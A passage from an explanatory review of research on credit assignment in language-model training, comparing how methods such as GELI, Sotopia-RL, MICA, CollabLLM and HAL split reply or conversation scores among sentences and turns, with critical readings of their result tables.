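and gives the sentence a share of uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ. Suppose a reply has two sentences with unrelated influence vectors, one twice as long as the other. The solution is u = 2 and u = 1, so the sentences get two thirds and one third of the score. If every β were 1, they would get 80% and 20%. The bargaining evens out the shares, which Chen and colleagues want because a reply may need several sentences that each do a different job.

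In the last step, a small network gives each token a positive weight, and the method scales the weights so that they add up to 1 within each sentence. Multiplying a token's weight by its sentence's share gives its overall weight, w. PPO then uses

token's signal = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clip(w / average w)]

where A is the reply's score minus the score PPO expected, λ sets how much the weights matter, and clip keeps extreme values within limits. With λ at 0.5, a token with twice the average weight gets 1.5 times the usual signal, and one with half the average gets 0.75 times.

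Neither the sentence shares nor the token weights can be negative, so if the long reply about the presentation scores better than expected, every token in it becomes more likely, including the false statistic. In their own theory, Chen and colleagues say standard RLHF is unstable partly because one score pushes almost all the tokens in a reply in the same direction. Their method changes how strongly each token is pushed, but not the direction.

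The sentence shares may also be less reliable than the mathematics suggests. An embedding contains thousands of numbers, and the regression estimates their effect on the score from at most three variants. Deleting "slides" from "Run through the slides once" breaks the grammar, so a lower score may be weak evidence about the value of the advice.

### What the results support

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B on HH-RLHF with PPO, using a 2-billion-parameter reward model. They tested the full method and two variants. One variant shares the score among sentences but divides it evenly within each sentence. The other adjusts the token weights but treats all sentences equally. GPT-4o-mini and a larger reward model, RM-Gemma-7B, each compared the replies. The table gives the full method's wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

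| Full method against | GPT-4o-mini | RM-Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 53.0% to 36.5% | 51.1% to 39.5% |
| Attention weights | 51.5% to 38.0% | 48.7% to 43.8% |
| Shapley values | 48.1% to 43.1% | 45.8% to 44.1% |
| Sentence-only version | 54.5% to 35.4% | 49.5% to 44.6% |
| Token-only version | 48.6% to 41.6% | 52.2% to 43.5% |

The lead over standard RLHF looks solid, and it was larger when the team repeated the experiment with two smaller policies (58.1% to 28.4% for Gemma-2-2B and 56.8% to 29.8% for Qwen3-4B). The lead over Shapley values is much smaller, and on one set of harmful prompts the Shapley-trained policy did better when judged by RM-Gemma-7B.

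These figures give little support to the claim that sentences are the right unit. If anything, the token adjustments contributed slightly more to the quality of the replies. When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, the full method beat its sentence-only version by 19 points and its token-only version by 7. The order reversed when RM-Gemma-7B was the judge, with leads of 5 and 9 points. In a separate comparison with standard RLHF, the sentence-only version won 48.5% to 39.1% and the token-only version 51.4% to 38.8%.

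The case for sentence-level rewards therefore depends on stability. Chen and colleagues measured how much PPO's objective changed between logged points and how far each policy ended up from its starting model (its KL divergence). The figures are averages over three runs, and lower values mean greater stability.

| Method | Jumps, first 1,000 steps | Jumps, last 1,000 steps | KL, last 1,000 steps |
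|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Sentence-only | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Token-only | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Full method | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

Early in training, the sentence-only version was much steadier than the token-only one, but by the end the difference had nearly disappeared. Even the early gap is uncertain, because the spread around each average was about 0.02, several times the gap between the two versions. The full method also ended up almost as far from its starting model as the token-only version did.

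The most dramatic evidence comes from raising the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the policy. At a little over three times the usual rate, the rewards of the policies trained with attention weights and with Shapley values fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run. After about 450 steps, the attention-trained policy also began to swing sharply away from its starting model. The full method did not collapse, but this was a single illustrative run, at a rate that a developer would normally lower at the first sign of instability.

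Other tests at raised learning rates had similar results. The token-only version moved away from its starting model fastest, while standard RLHF and the sentence-only version generally stayed closest to it. A single score for the whole reply was thus no worse than sentence rewards at preventing this drift, so the tests give more reason to be cautious about token rewards than to split the score.

The full method also takes 21.2 seconds per training step, compared with 11.7 for standard RLHF, mostly because the reward model has to score so many altered replies. Chen and colleagues gave every method the same number of steps. Standard RLHF could have run about 80% more steps in the time the full method needed, but they did not test whether that would have closed the gap.

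All these win rates are models' estimates of human approval. RM-Gemma-7B is from the same family as the reward model used in training, so it may make some of the same mistakes. RM-Gemma-7B and GPT-4o-mini give conflicting results on whether the sentence shares or the token weights improved the replies more, and Chen and colleagues did not ask people to judge which did.

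## Can a conversation's score be divided among its turns?

When someone rates a half-hour chatbot conversation 80 out of 100, that one number covers dozens of replies. Dividing it among the turns is harder than splitting a reply's score among its sentences, because each reply changes what the person says next. A reply may help only several turns later, or succeed only because of something said earlier.

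### Good replies and good conversations

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that the replies with the highest individual rewards may not make the best conversation. In its example, a person wants help with an article, and a model rewarded for each reply may draft a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't fit together. Asking whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone adds no text to the article, but may make it better.

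They found a similar case in their experiments. A simulated user asked for code to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code at once, but the code also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about the details first. A judge model that scored only helpfulness rated the code higher. A test of the result gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the team simulated the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher because the user's answers led to a correct solution. "Oh no. What's it on?" has the same disadvantage when single replies are compared.

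Judging whole conversations would avoid this, but Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *MUSIC* that comparing two long conversations takes people far more time than comparing two replies. The pairs in common preference datasets therefore usually differ only in the last turn. A single rating at the end of a session takes much less effort to collect and is often the only feedback available.

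The simplest way to train on a session score is to give every turn the same credit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used alternative to PPO, samples several conversations from the same starting point. Each conversation's advantage is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the group average, and GRPO applies that advantage to everything the policy wrote in the conversation. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a mistake and its later repair then receive the same advantage. If every conversation in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

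Longer conversations also make the credit noisier. In the earlier example of a ten-sentence reply, it took 36 replies to reduce the error in a sentence's average credit to 0.5. If the policy speaks 80 times in a conversation, it would take 316 conversations to reach the same error for a turn, under the same assumptions.

### Turn scores that add up

In *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) tried to divide real session scores among turns. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes and 159 turns. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt during it.

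Their method, GELI, trains a reward model to score every turn so that the scores add up to the listener's rating. The training penalty is

(session score − sum of turn scores)²

To save computation, GELI scores a random sample of turns and multiplies their average by the number of turns in the conversation.

A conversation's score can be divided among its turns in many ways that add up to the same total. A score of 6 over three turns could be split into 2, 2 and 2, or 6, 0 and 0, or 9, 0 and −3. Training on many conversations narrows the possible divisions, because one reward model has to fit all the conversations. If conversations with jokes get higher ratings, for example, the model should learn to score jokes higher. But Lee and colleagues trained on only 500 conversations, and about 77% of the ratings were 70 or higher, so the model had little variation to learn from. Without further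 guidance, it gave most turns a score close to the average.

GELI therefore adds a signal from the listener's face. An image classifier labels the listener's expression as positive (1) or not (0), and training penalises the reward model when its score for a turn differs from that label:

total penalty = λ × session penalty + (1 − λ) × expression penalty

λ sets the weight of the session score. The trained reward model takes only text as input, so it can score a chatbot's replies when no face is visible.

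Facial expressions are a weak guide to how a reply comes across in a transcript. Lee and colleagues had people read transcripts and predict whether the next utterance would make the listener feel positive. Predictions were only 0.087 higher for utterances that had drawn a positive expression than for those that had not. A difference of 1 would mean perfect separation.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), the successor to GELI, uses a language model to divide the score. OpenAI's o3-mini takes the transcript and the session score, identifies the utterances that mattered, and assigns each a positive or negative number so that the numbers add up to the session score. One version uses only the transcript, while the other also uses written descriptions of the listener's pitch, loudness, gaze, nods, smiles and facial emotions. A small text-only reward model then learns to predict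 o3-mini's numbers.

### What the raters chose

Both studies used PPO with different reward models to train Llama 2, an open chat model from 2023. The 2025 study then asked crowdworkers to assess the resulting replies and the person's original reply from the CANDOR conversation.

| Source of the reply | Would talk to again | Emotional connection | Interesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the conversation | 8.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
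| Llama 2 before this training | 16.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Trained on the split session score alone | 2.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Trained on the sentiment of the words alone | 11.3% | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Trained on facial expressions alone | 9.3% | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| GELI (session score and expressions) | 23.3% | 27.0% | 19.3% |
| o3-mini's division, words only | 20.0% | 23.7% | 18.0% |
| o3-mini's division, words and reactions | 21.3% | 25.0% | 21.7% |

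For each example, workers read part of a conversation and eight anonymous replies in random order. For each question, they ticked every reply that qualified, or none. Each percentage is the share of examples in which they ticked that source's reply. The workers never talked to any of the models and judged each one by a single reply at a time, so GELI's 23.3% isn't the share of users who would return to it.

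The study gives the number of examples as 150 in one place and 300 in another, but the averages fit only three groups of 100. The averages and their spread imply that GELI scored 20%, 23% and 27% in the three groups, and the untrained model 13%, 13% and 23%. The differences between groups come from the examples and the raters. The researchers trained each reward model and policy only once, so they could not measure variation between training runs.

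Lee and colleagues' original evaluation had similar results. Workers would talk again to the untrained model in 28.0% of cases, to the one trained on the split session score alone in 11.3%, and to GELI in 41.7%. These figures are higher than the successor's, which may reflect different workers or the smaller choice of six replies. The successor's measurements of GELI's reward model are identical to the original ones, so both sets of ratings probably come from the same training run.

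Training on the split session score alone made the policy's replies considerably worse. In one CANDOR conversation, a speaker explains that companies pay for their opinions on websites, and the other person says only "All right." The policy trained on the split score replied, "Totally cool, I oh, uh, totally agree with you. Real cool."

Crowdworkers chose such human replies less often than the untrained model's on five of the six social measures, with a tie on how interesting they were, and less often than GELI's on all six. A brief "All right" can keep a spoken conversation moving when the listener also hears the tone and sees the speaker's face, but it looks dull in writing next to seven alternatives. GELI's results are therefore evidence that people approve of its replies, not that the replies are humanlike.

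### A good total, a poor division

The researchers also checked the reward models directly. The table shows the typical error in the predicted session score (the square root of the reported mean squared error) and how much higher the reward model scored turns that met with a positive expression.

| Reward model | Error in session score, points | Extra reward for turns with a positive expression |
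|---|---|---|
| Average score for every conversation | 15.7 | 0.000 |
| Split session score alone | 13.1 | 0.007 |
| Facial expressions alone | 39.3 | 0.256 |
| GELI | 13.3 | 0.063 |
| o3-mini's division, words only | 5.0 | −0.001 |
| o3-mini's division, words and reactions | 4.9 | 0.012 |

The words-only version fitted the session scores closely, but its turn scores were no higher when the listener looked pleased. Matching the total is weak evidence that the score was divided correctly among the turns. Giving every turn an equal share would match the total perfectly without identifying any good replies. And o3-mini was told the session score, so it could make its turn scores add up with simple arithmetic.

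In one conversation, a speaker asks whether the other person has finished college. GELI and the words-only version scored the question as neutral or slightly positive, probably because it sounds interested. The version with reactions scored it as clearly negative, perhaps because the listener seemed uncomfortable. But the final reward model reads only text, so it may learn to give questions about college low scores even when the listener would be happy to answer.

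Facial expressions aren't a perfect test of a division either, since people smile out of politeness and can value a remark without smiling. The words-only version improved the policy, raising the share of replies that made workers want to talk again from 16.3% to 20.0%. This may be because o3-mini applies its own standard for a good reply. If so, it is acting as a judge model and adding new judgements, and the session score may contribute little. Having o3-mini score the turns without the session score would test this, but none of the eight sources in the comparison did so.

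### Credit in hindsight

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that turn rewards add up to the conversation's score. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to play characters with private goals in negotiations and other social situations. They argue that an utterance's quality is only loosely tied to the outcome, since a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation.

GPT-4o first scored how well a character had achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. It then reread the conversation and gave each utterance a share of the credit, from 0 to 1. Each utterance's reward was its share multiplied by the final score, so a share of 0.8 in a conversation that scored 9 received 7.2. The team compared this with other ways of assigning credit on difficult scenarios, with GPT-4o as the judge.

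| Reward for each utterance | Goal score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.76 |
| The full conversation score | 5.61 |
| The full score for one utterance, zero for the rest | 6.64 |
| Shares that must add up to the full score | 6.74 |
| Independent shares | 7.21 |
| Independent shares for three attributes | 7.81 |

Yu and colleagues found that giving every utterance the conversation's score made the policy worse, while shares that had to add up to that score left it about the same. One possible reason is that a fixed total penalises long conversations. If every utterance is equally useful and the conversation scores 9, each earns 1.8 when there are five utterances but only 0.9 when there are ten. With independent shares, each could earn the full 9. Unlike GELI's shares, Yu and colleagues' could not be negative, so this isn't a direct test of GELI, but it casts doubt on the idea that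 turn rewards should add up to the session score.

The three attributes were achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. Training on the relationship alone gave a goal score of 7.24, about the same as training on the goal, and training on the average of all three did best. Yu and colleagues suggest that the attributes capture different parts of a good interaction and together make it harder for the policy to overfit to any one of them.

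Human raters saw much less benefit from the two extra attributes than GPT-4o did. They gave goal scores of 5.41 to an earlier method, 5.80 to the policy trained on goal shares and 5.89 to the one trained on all three attributes. Adding the two attributes therefore raised the human score by only 0.09, compared with 0.60 when GPT-4o was the judge. GPT-4o had also labelled the training data, although the improvement held up with several other judge models. The human scores support giving credit by utterance more than they support using several attributes. However, they come from a comparison with a different method, and human raters did not score the policy trained with the same reward for every utterance.

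Hindsight mattered more than the extra attributes, according to GPT-4o's scores. The goal score was 7.81 when GPT-4o read the whole conversation before labelling each utterance, but 6.69, slightly below the starting model's score, when it read only the conversation up to that point. This is strong evidence that later turns contain information about earlier ones, at least for a judge model in simulated conversations. The reward model used during training had no access to later turns, so it learned to predict GPT-4o's labels from the conversation so far.

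### When every turn has its own reward

GELI and Sotopia-RL start with a score for the whole conversation and infer the turn rewards from it. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with a judgement of every turn, and so could test whether rewarding each turn works better than using a total made from the same judgements.

Their policy comforted simulated users. After each reply, a judge model updated three numbers, x, y and z, representing the user's unmet needs for understanding, emotional comfort and encouragement. The distance from having no unmet needs is √(x² + y² + z²), and a reply's reward is the amount by which it reduces that distance. If the needs go from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reply's reward is 2. Over a whole conversation, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total reward is the starting distance minus the final one and doesn't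 show which replies helped.

The table shows scores on EMPA, a test of emotional support with simulated users, averaged over three training runs. The team used REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, with both forms of the reward.

| Method | Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 15.7 | 68.9 |
| GRPO | Total | 28.2 | 73.6 |
| REINFORCE++ | Total | 31.7 | 74.2 |
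| REINFORCE++ | By turn | 50.3 | 78.3 |
| MICA | By turn, with later rewards | 58.2 | 84.2 |

The gap between the two REINFORCE++ rows is large for the smaller model and modest for the larger one. It comes mainly from which turns get credit, although the rewards are also scaled differently. MICA does better still. It credits each reply for its immediate effect and for the rewards that follow, which count 5% less with each turn, so a question that leads to a breakthrough two turns later can earn credit.

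These results depend on a judge model that can assess the user's state after every reply, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to get in practice. The training and the main test also used the same kind of simulated user. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.8 with MICA and 54.6 with GRPO. *EIBench* (2026) similarly uses changes in a simulated user's state as turn rewards.

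A simpler formula for GRPO comes from Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*. It averages the turn rewards in each conversation, then finds the mean and standard deviation of those averages across the group. The advantage of a turn is

(turn reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

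Suppose a group contains two conversations of three turns, with rewards of (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). Their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3, so the group mean is 1/2 and the standard deviation is 1/6. The first turn of the first conversation has an advantage of (1 − 1/2) / (1/6) = 3.

| Turn rewards | Average | Standard GRPO advantages | Turn-level advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, −3, 3 |
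| 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 | −1, −1, −1 | −3, −3, 3 |

The turn-level advantages average 1 in the first conversation and −1 in the second, the same as in standard GRPO. But training now discourages the weak middle turn of the better conversation and encourages the good last turn of the worse one.

If a conversation has only one score, the formula can't divide it among the turns. Every turn receives the same score, and the result is standard GRPO again. The formula also credits each turn only with its own reward, so unlike MICA it gives no extra credit to a question that raises later rewards. And because averages vary less than single-turn rewards, the advantages tend to grow with the length of the conversation. If turn rewards were independent, the advantages would be about three times as large in a nine-turn conversation as in a one-turn conversation.

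Li, Chang and colleagues trained a model to play the customer in sales calls. Half of each turn's reward measured how well the whole conversation fitted the customer's profile, and half measured the turn itself. A judge model that used the same criteria as the reward rated the simulated customer as more natural after training. But the team did not compare turn-level advantages with standard ones, so it is unclear whether the turn-level calculation helped. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) also scores turns and sessions separately when training sales agents, with rules for repetition, length and tone at each turn and another reward for the session.

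### Simulating what comes next

A developer can also estimate a reply's value by taking one conversation, trying two different replies at the same point and continuing from each. The difference in later scores is better evidence of what the reply contributed than a comparison between two separate conversations, which may differ in dozens of other ways.

CollabLLM does this with a language model playing the user. The reward for a reply is the average score of several simulated continuations, where

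conversation score = task success + judge model's rating − penalty for length

The rating covers qualities such as how well the model engages the user. Exploring every possible conversation is impractical, since trying three replies at each of ten turns would produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, conversations. CollabLLM therefore looks only a few turns ahead. In a document-editing test, this gave better results than three rewards based on the immediate reply, and looking two turns ahead offered a good balance between quality and computation.

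Wu, Galley and colleagues then tested the method with 201 people, who each spent at least eight turns writing a document with an assistant. Compared with the original Llama-3.1-8B, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6%, and people finished 10.4% faster. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns, while CollabLLM's rose. These ratings are better evidence of human approval than the CANDOR ratings, because the participants judged conversations they had taken part in.

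However, the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking ahead. It compared CollabLLM with the original model and the same model instructed to ask more questions, neither of which had been trained on immediate rewards. The instructed version asked unnecessary questions, and people took longer with it than with CollabLLM.

CollabLLM had a milder form of the same fault. Some users complained that it asked for information they had already given. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it directly answered only 72% of the clear questions, down from 90%. A simulated user always has time to answer another question, which may make questions look more useful than they are to someone in a hurry.

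### Better scores for whole conversations

Looking ahead also requires a good score for the resulting conversation. MUSIC trains a reward model for this purpose, using pairs of conversations that differ over several turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes two continuations of a real conversation, playing both the user and the assistant. In one, the assistant answers normally. In the other, it secretly answers a slightly different question at each turn, so its replies sound competent but miss the point. The reward model gives each conversation one score and learns to score the normal version higher.

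Li, Zhang and colleagues added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary preference pairs. They then used a reward model trained on both sets to choose the best of several replies at each of three turns. In comparisons judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the resulting conversations beat those chosen by a reward model trained without the new pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of replies to choose from. The new pairs also raised accuracy on RewardBench, which tests mostly single replies, from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of that gain came from reasoning questions, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

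Gemini produced the training conversations and judged the results, so the gain may partly reflect its preferences. The conversations were also short, and the worse ones contained a faulty reply at every new turn. A reward model could learn to recognise faults in individual replies without learning to recognise when a well-written introduction and a well-written conclusion don't belong in the same article.

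## Do these rewards make models converse like people?

Most of the rewards described so far come from judgements of which reply or conversation is better, so they train models for human approval. Approval and human-likeness don't always rise together, so a model trained for one may not gain the other. In the CANDOR study, crowdworkers chose GELI's replies more often than the actual participant's replies.

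### Enjoyable but not human

For *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues had crowdworkers chat for six turns with a small chatbot or another person. The crowdworkers then rated, on four-point scales, how much they had enjoyed the conversation and whether they thought their partner was a bot or a human. The team tested 28 versions of the bot, changing how often it repeated itself, used rare words or asked questions. These were settings rather than rewards, but the results help to show which habits people enjoy and which seem human.

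| Partner | Turns with a question | Enjoyment | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 28.8% | 3.04 | 3.35 |
| Bot with no adjustments | 80.9% | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Bot with less repetition | 50.0% | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Less repetition, hardly any questions | 2.0% | 2.84 | 2.46 |
| Less repetition, frequent questions | 65.7% | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Less repetition, nearly constant questions | 99.5% | 2.74 | 2.19 |

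Reducing repetition improved scores for both enjoyment and humanness, so the two goals overlap. But the most enjoyable bot asked questions more than twice as often as people do, and while it almost matched people on enjoyment, it scored one point lower on humanness. Humanness also seems to fall as bots ask questions more often, but this trend is weaker evidence than the one-point gap because each score is uncertain by about 0.1.

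Only 11.9% of crowdworkers who talked to the bot that asked a question in nearly every turn said it asked too many. Their task was to get to know each other, which makes questions more welcome than elsewhere. The bots were also tiny by current standards, so the size of the gap is out of date.

### Asking before answering

People in conversation check that they have understood each other, which linguists call grounding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three ways of doing it: clarifying ("Did you mean...?"), acknowledging ("I see") and asking a follow-up question ("What's it on?").

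The researchers took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a language model the conversation up to that point and had it write its own next message. GPT-4 then labelled both the human's message and the model's. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked a follow-up question in 27.9% of their messages, compared with 10.8% for GPT-3.5.

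Part of this gap comes from the counting method. Each message had one label, and a message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. A model that writes "I understand" and then gives three sentences of advice gets no credit for the acknowledgement. People do converse differently from that, but the model may still have shown understanding.

Shaikh and colleagues concluded that preference training reduces grounding. In one test, they compared a version of the open model Mistral trained only to imitate examples with one also trained with DPO. The table shows the share of messages containing each grounding act in the emotional support conversations.

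| Writer | Follow-up question | Acknowledgement | Clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporter | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral, imitation only | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral, after DPO | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |

Of the three acts, DPO reduced only follow-up questions, and the three together became slightly more common. The timing of the acts fits the conclusion better, because all three coincided less often with the human supporter's after DPO, but each drop was smaller than its margin of error. The evidence that models ground less than people is therefore much stronger than this evidence that preference training is the cause.

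Simply instructing GPT-3.5 to ground more made it do so too often. It asked follow-up questions in 42.3% of messages, and the timing of its clarifications matched the human supporters' no better than chance.

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied real conversations with chatbots in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* and found that models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. But these humans were the chatbots' users, who have a different role in the conversation. In other conversations in the study, a person played the assistant and clarified in only 2% of turns, the same rate as the models.

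Human and model assistants differed more in how much they said. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with models and 3% with human assistants. These comparisons are rough because the tasks were not identical. Still, one would expect training on overall preferences to lead to over-answering, since voters consistently favour longer replies.

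Researchers have since tried to train models to ask clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) reviews several methods and notes that clarifying "remains scarce in practice". One method simulates users, scores each possible question by the accuracy of the final answer, and uses DPO to teach the model to ask only when necessary. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds a benchmark and training for open-ended conversations. But rewarding better final answers trains models for approval, and the most useful number of questions may be more or fewer than a person would ask.

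### A score built from Turing tests

Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, trained directly for human-likeness. Their data came from Turing test games in which an investigator chatted with a person and a model, then said which was the person. They dropped games in which either conversation was under 50 words, leaving 557 of 1,116. Investigators had correctly identified the person in only 54.6% of these, so their explanations for their choices were a poor guide to what makes a conversation human.

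The team instead showed GPT-5 both conversations from each game and asked it to identify the person and give three to five reasons. It was right 64.8% of the time. An algorithm grouped GPT-5's 2,735 reasons by similarity, and a language model condensed the groups into 32 traits.

GPT-5 then read one partner's messages at a time and rated each trait from 1 to 5. The team fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting one of two outcomes, to learn how well each rating predicted which partners were really human. It classified 77.5% of partners correctly in cross-validation, and 77.1% using only the 16 traits with the largest weights. The human-likeness score is

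score = Σ (weight × rating) − 2.662

and the probability that the partner is human is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). These are nine of the 16 weights:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps replies brief and casual | +1.37 |
| Makes small typos, uses informal grammar | +0.71 |
| Types in lowercase | +0.47 |
| Builds on the other person's message | +0.31 |
| Sometimes gets impatient and ends the chat | +0.26 |
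| Uses playful humour | −0.31 |
| Asks natural follow-up questions | −0.43 |
| Makes niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Uses natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

Suppose GPT-5 rates two writers on brevity and follow-up questions. One texts like "Oh no. What's it on?" and gets a 5 and a 4. The other writes like the long reply about the presentation and gets a 2 and a 1. Compared with the second writer, the first gains 3 × 1.37 = 4.1 points for brevity but loses 3 × 0.43 = 1.3 for asking questions, so the questions would make the first writer seem less human.

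The negative weight on asking questions doesn't mean that people rarely ask them. The models in these games had to pass as people and may have overused questions, jokes and idioms. The traits also overlap, and a regression can give a trait a negative weight when related traits already account for its effect.

Hasan and colleagues' printed formula appears to contradict their explanation of the score. They label people 1 and models 0, but print the formula as the probability of a 0, so a high score would indicate a machine. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the penalty they used in training treats the same quantity as the probability of a human. In a separate set of 146 conversations about cancer care, human patients also scored 3.02 points higher than simulated ones. The simulated patients wrote longer turns, about 25 words against 20, so brevity may explain part of that difference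 too.

### Training on the score

To create training data, the team invented 1,800 patients, each with a biography, a medical condition and a reason for seeing a doctor. Eight models wrote conversations for these patients, and GPT-5 scored each conversation. The team kept 7,175 pairs in which one conversation scored clearly higher than the other, and used DPO to train seven open models to prefer the higher-scoring one. The reward is fine-grained in that it covers 16 attributes, but it gives the whole conversation a single score instead of scoring its parts.

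Sixty-nine people then played the doctor, chatting with two simulated patients side by side for at least two turns each, and said which seemed more human. An answer of "certainly" counted as a full win, "likely" as three quarters of a win, and a tie as half.

| Model | Win rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained with HAL | 61.8% | 1557 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 53.6% | 1519 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.3% | 1424 |

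These win rates come from 326 comparisons. The trained model's 61.8% is an average over both opponents, not its win rate against the original Qwen model. The counts imply that only 108 comparisons were between those two models. The Elo ratings imply that the trained model would score about 55% against the original, a lead small enough that it could be chance. Hasan and colleagues give no margin of error. The bigger gap is between GPT-4o-mini and the original Qwen model, which had no HAL training.

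Brevity has almost twice the weight of any other trait and changed the most in training. A plain penalty for length might have achieved much of the same effect, but the team did not test one. Some other traits suit texting with a stranger better than seeing a doctor. Emojis, for example, have their own weight but never appeared in the medical conversations.

After training, the model's conversations also varied less in brevity, follow-up questions, steering the conversation and giving direct personal details. DPO always favoured the higher score, so it didn't reward the variation found among real people. A group of a hundred equally terse patients would be unconvincing, even if each one could pass for human alone.

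The most important gap in the evidence on detailed versus overall rewards is that no version learned from overall judgements of which conversation sounded more human. GPT-5 did better with trait ratings and fitted weights (77%) than when it picked the person directly (65%), but only the weights had learned from the right answers. Learning from people's overall judgements would also be flawed, because the investigators were barely better than chance, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn what people expect a human to sound like. HAL's final test measures the same expectation, since the "doctors" judged which of two artificial patients seemed human.

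### Ten skills for private messages

*Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer and more explicit list of criteria. Its system, AnthroDial, writes private messages in Chinese as an invented person. It chooses how long to wait before sending each message and can stay silent or end the conversation. A judge model checks five skills at every turn, such as casual style and suitable length, and five over the whole conversation, such as remembering facts and fitting the relationship. Each skill has a yes/no checklist.

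The team first trained the model to imitate 16,436 message decisions from conversations that had passed these checks, then used GRPO. Fixed weights determine 70% of the reward. In the other 30%, the weights shift towards skills the policy is bad at. The system keeps a running estimate of each skill between 0 and 1, and multiplies that skill's fixed weight by

1.2 − estimated skill

so a skill at 0.70 gets a multiplier of 0.50 and a skill at 0.95 gets 0.25. A further factor reduces a skill's weight when the conversation's score on it is far from the estimate, to concentrate training on what the policy is ready to learn. The side effect is that a conversation with a sudden breakthrough on a weak skill gets less credit for it.

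The shift was probably too small to matter much for Qwen3.6-27B, the larger of the two models Song and colleagues trained. After the imitation stage, it already scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the five turn-level skills, so the first multiplier raised the weakest skill's weight by only about a quarter relative to the strongest's. The researchers did not train a version with fixed weights alone, which would have settled whether the shift mattered.

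Song and colleagues' strictest measure is the share of valid conversations that pass every check in every turn. It rose from 16% before training to 19% after imitation and 39% after reinforcement learning, compared with 32% for Gemini-3.5-Flash, the best model without this training. Reinforcement learning raised the pass rate for individual turns from 76% to 88%, but the pass rate for whole-conversation checks slipped from 84% to 83%, mainly because the model became less proactive. Proactivity here includes keeping a chat going with a question, a small confession, a joke or a change of subject.

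No human rated these conversations. The reinforcement learning used the same judging process and the same pairings of characters and situations as the test, so the 39% partly measures how well the policy learned to score with one judge on pairings it had seen in training.

### Staying in character

Language models are bad at keeping a persona consistent throughout a long conversation. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a single turn of counselling. They suggest that RLHF is partly responsible because it rewards a helpful, upbeat manner.

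Researchers used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play a patient, a student and an ordinary chat partner, each with a written description. After every turn, a judge model checked whether the new message fitted the description, and the policy received a reward if it did. In relative terms, consistency rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 37.6% for the patient and 20.6% for the student. In an earlier test, 62% of the untrained chat partner's messages had fitted its description, so a 58.5% rise would bring it close to 100%.

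Consistency is easier to judge than human-likeness, so it is a good candidate for a reward at every turn. The judge model agreed with human raters in 90% of cases for the student, 88% for the patient and 75% for the chat partner. Human raters agreed with each other in 71% to 75% of cases. People's ratings of ten conversations also supported the improvement.

But people are not perfectly consistent. A patient who feels a little better after good counselling is behaving realistically, and this reward may penalise the change, as Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge. Their reward measures faithfulness to a written character, and whether that character resembles a real person depends on who wrote it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the patients' conditions, using clinical sources.

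### Rewards from people's reactions

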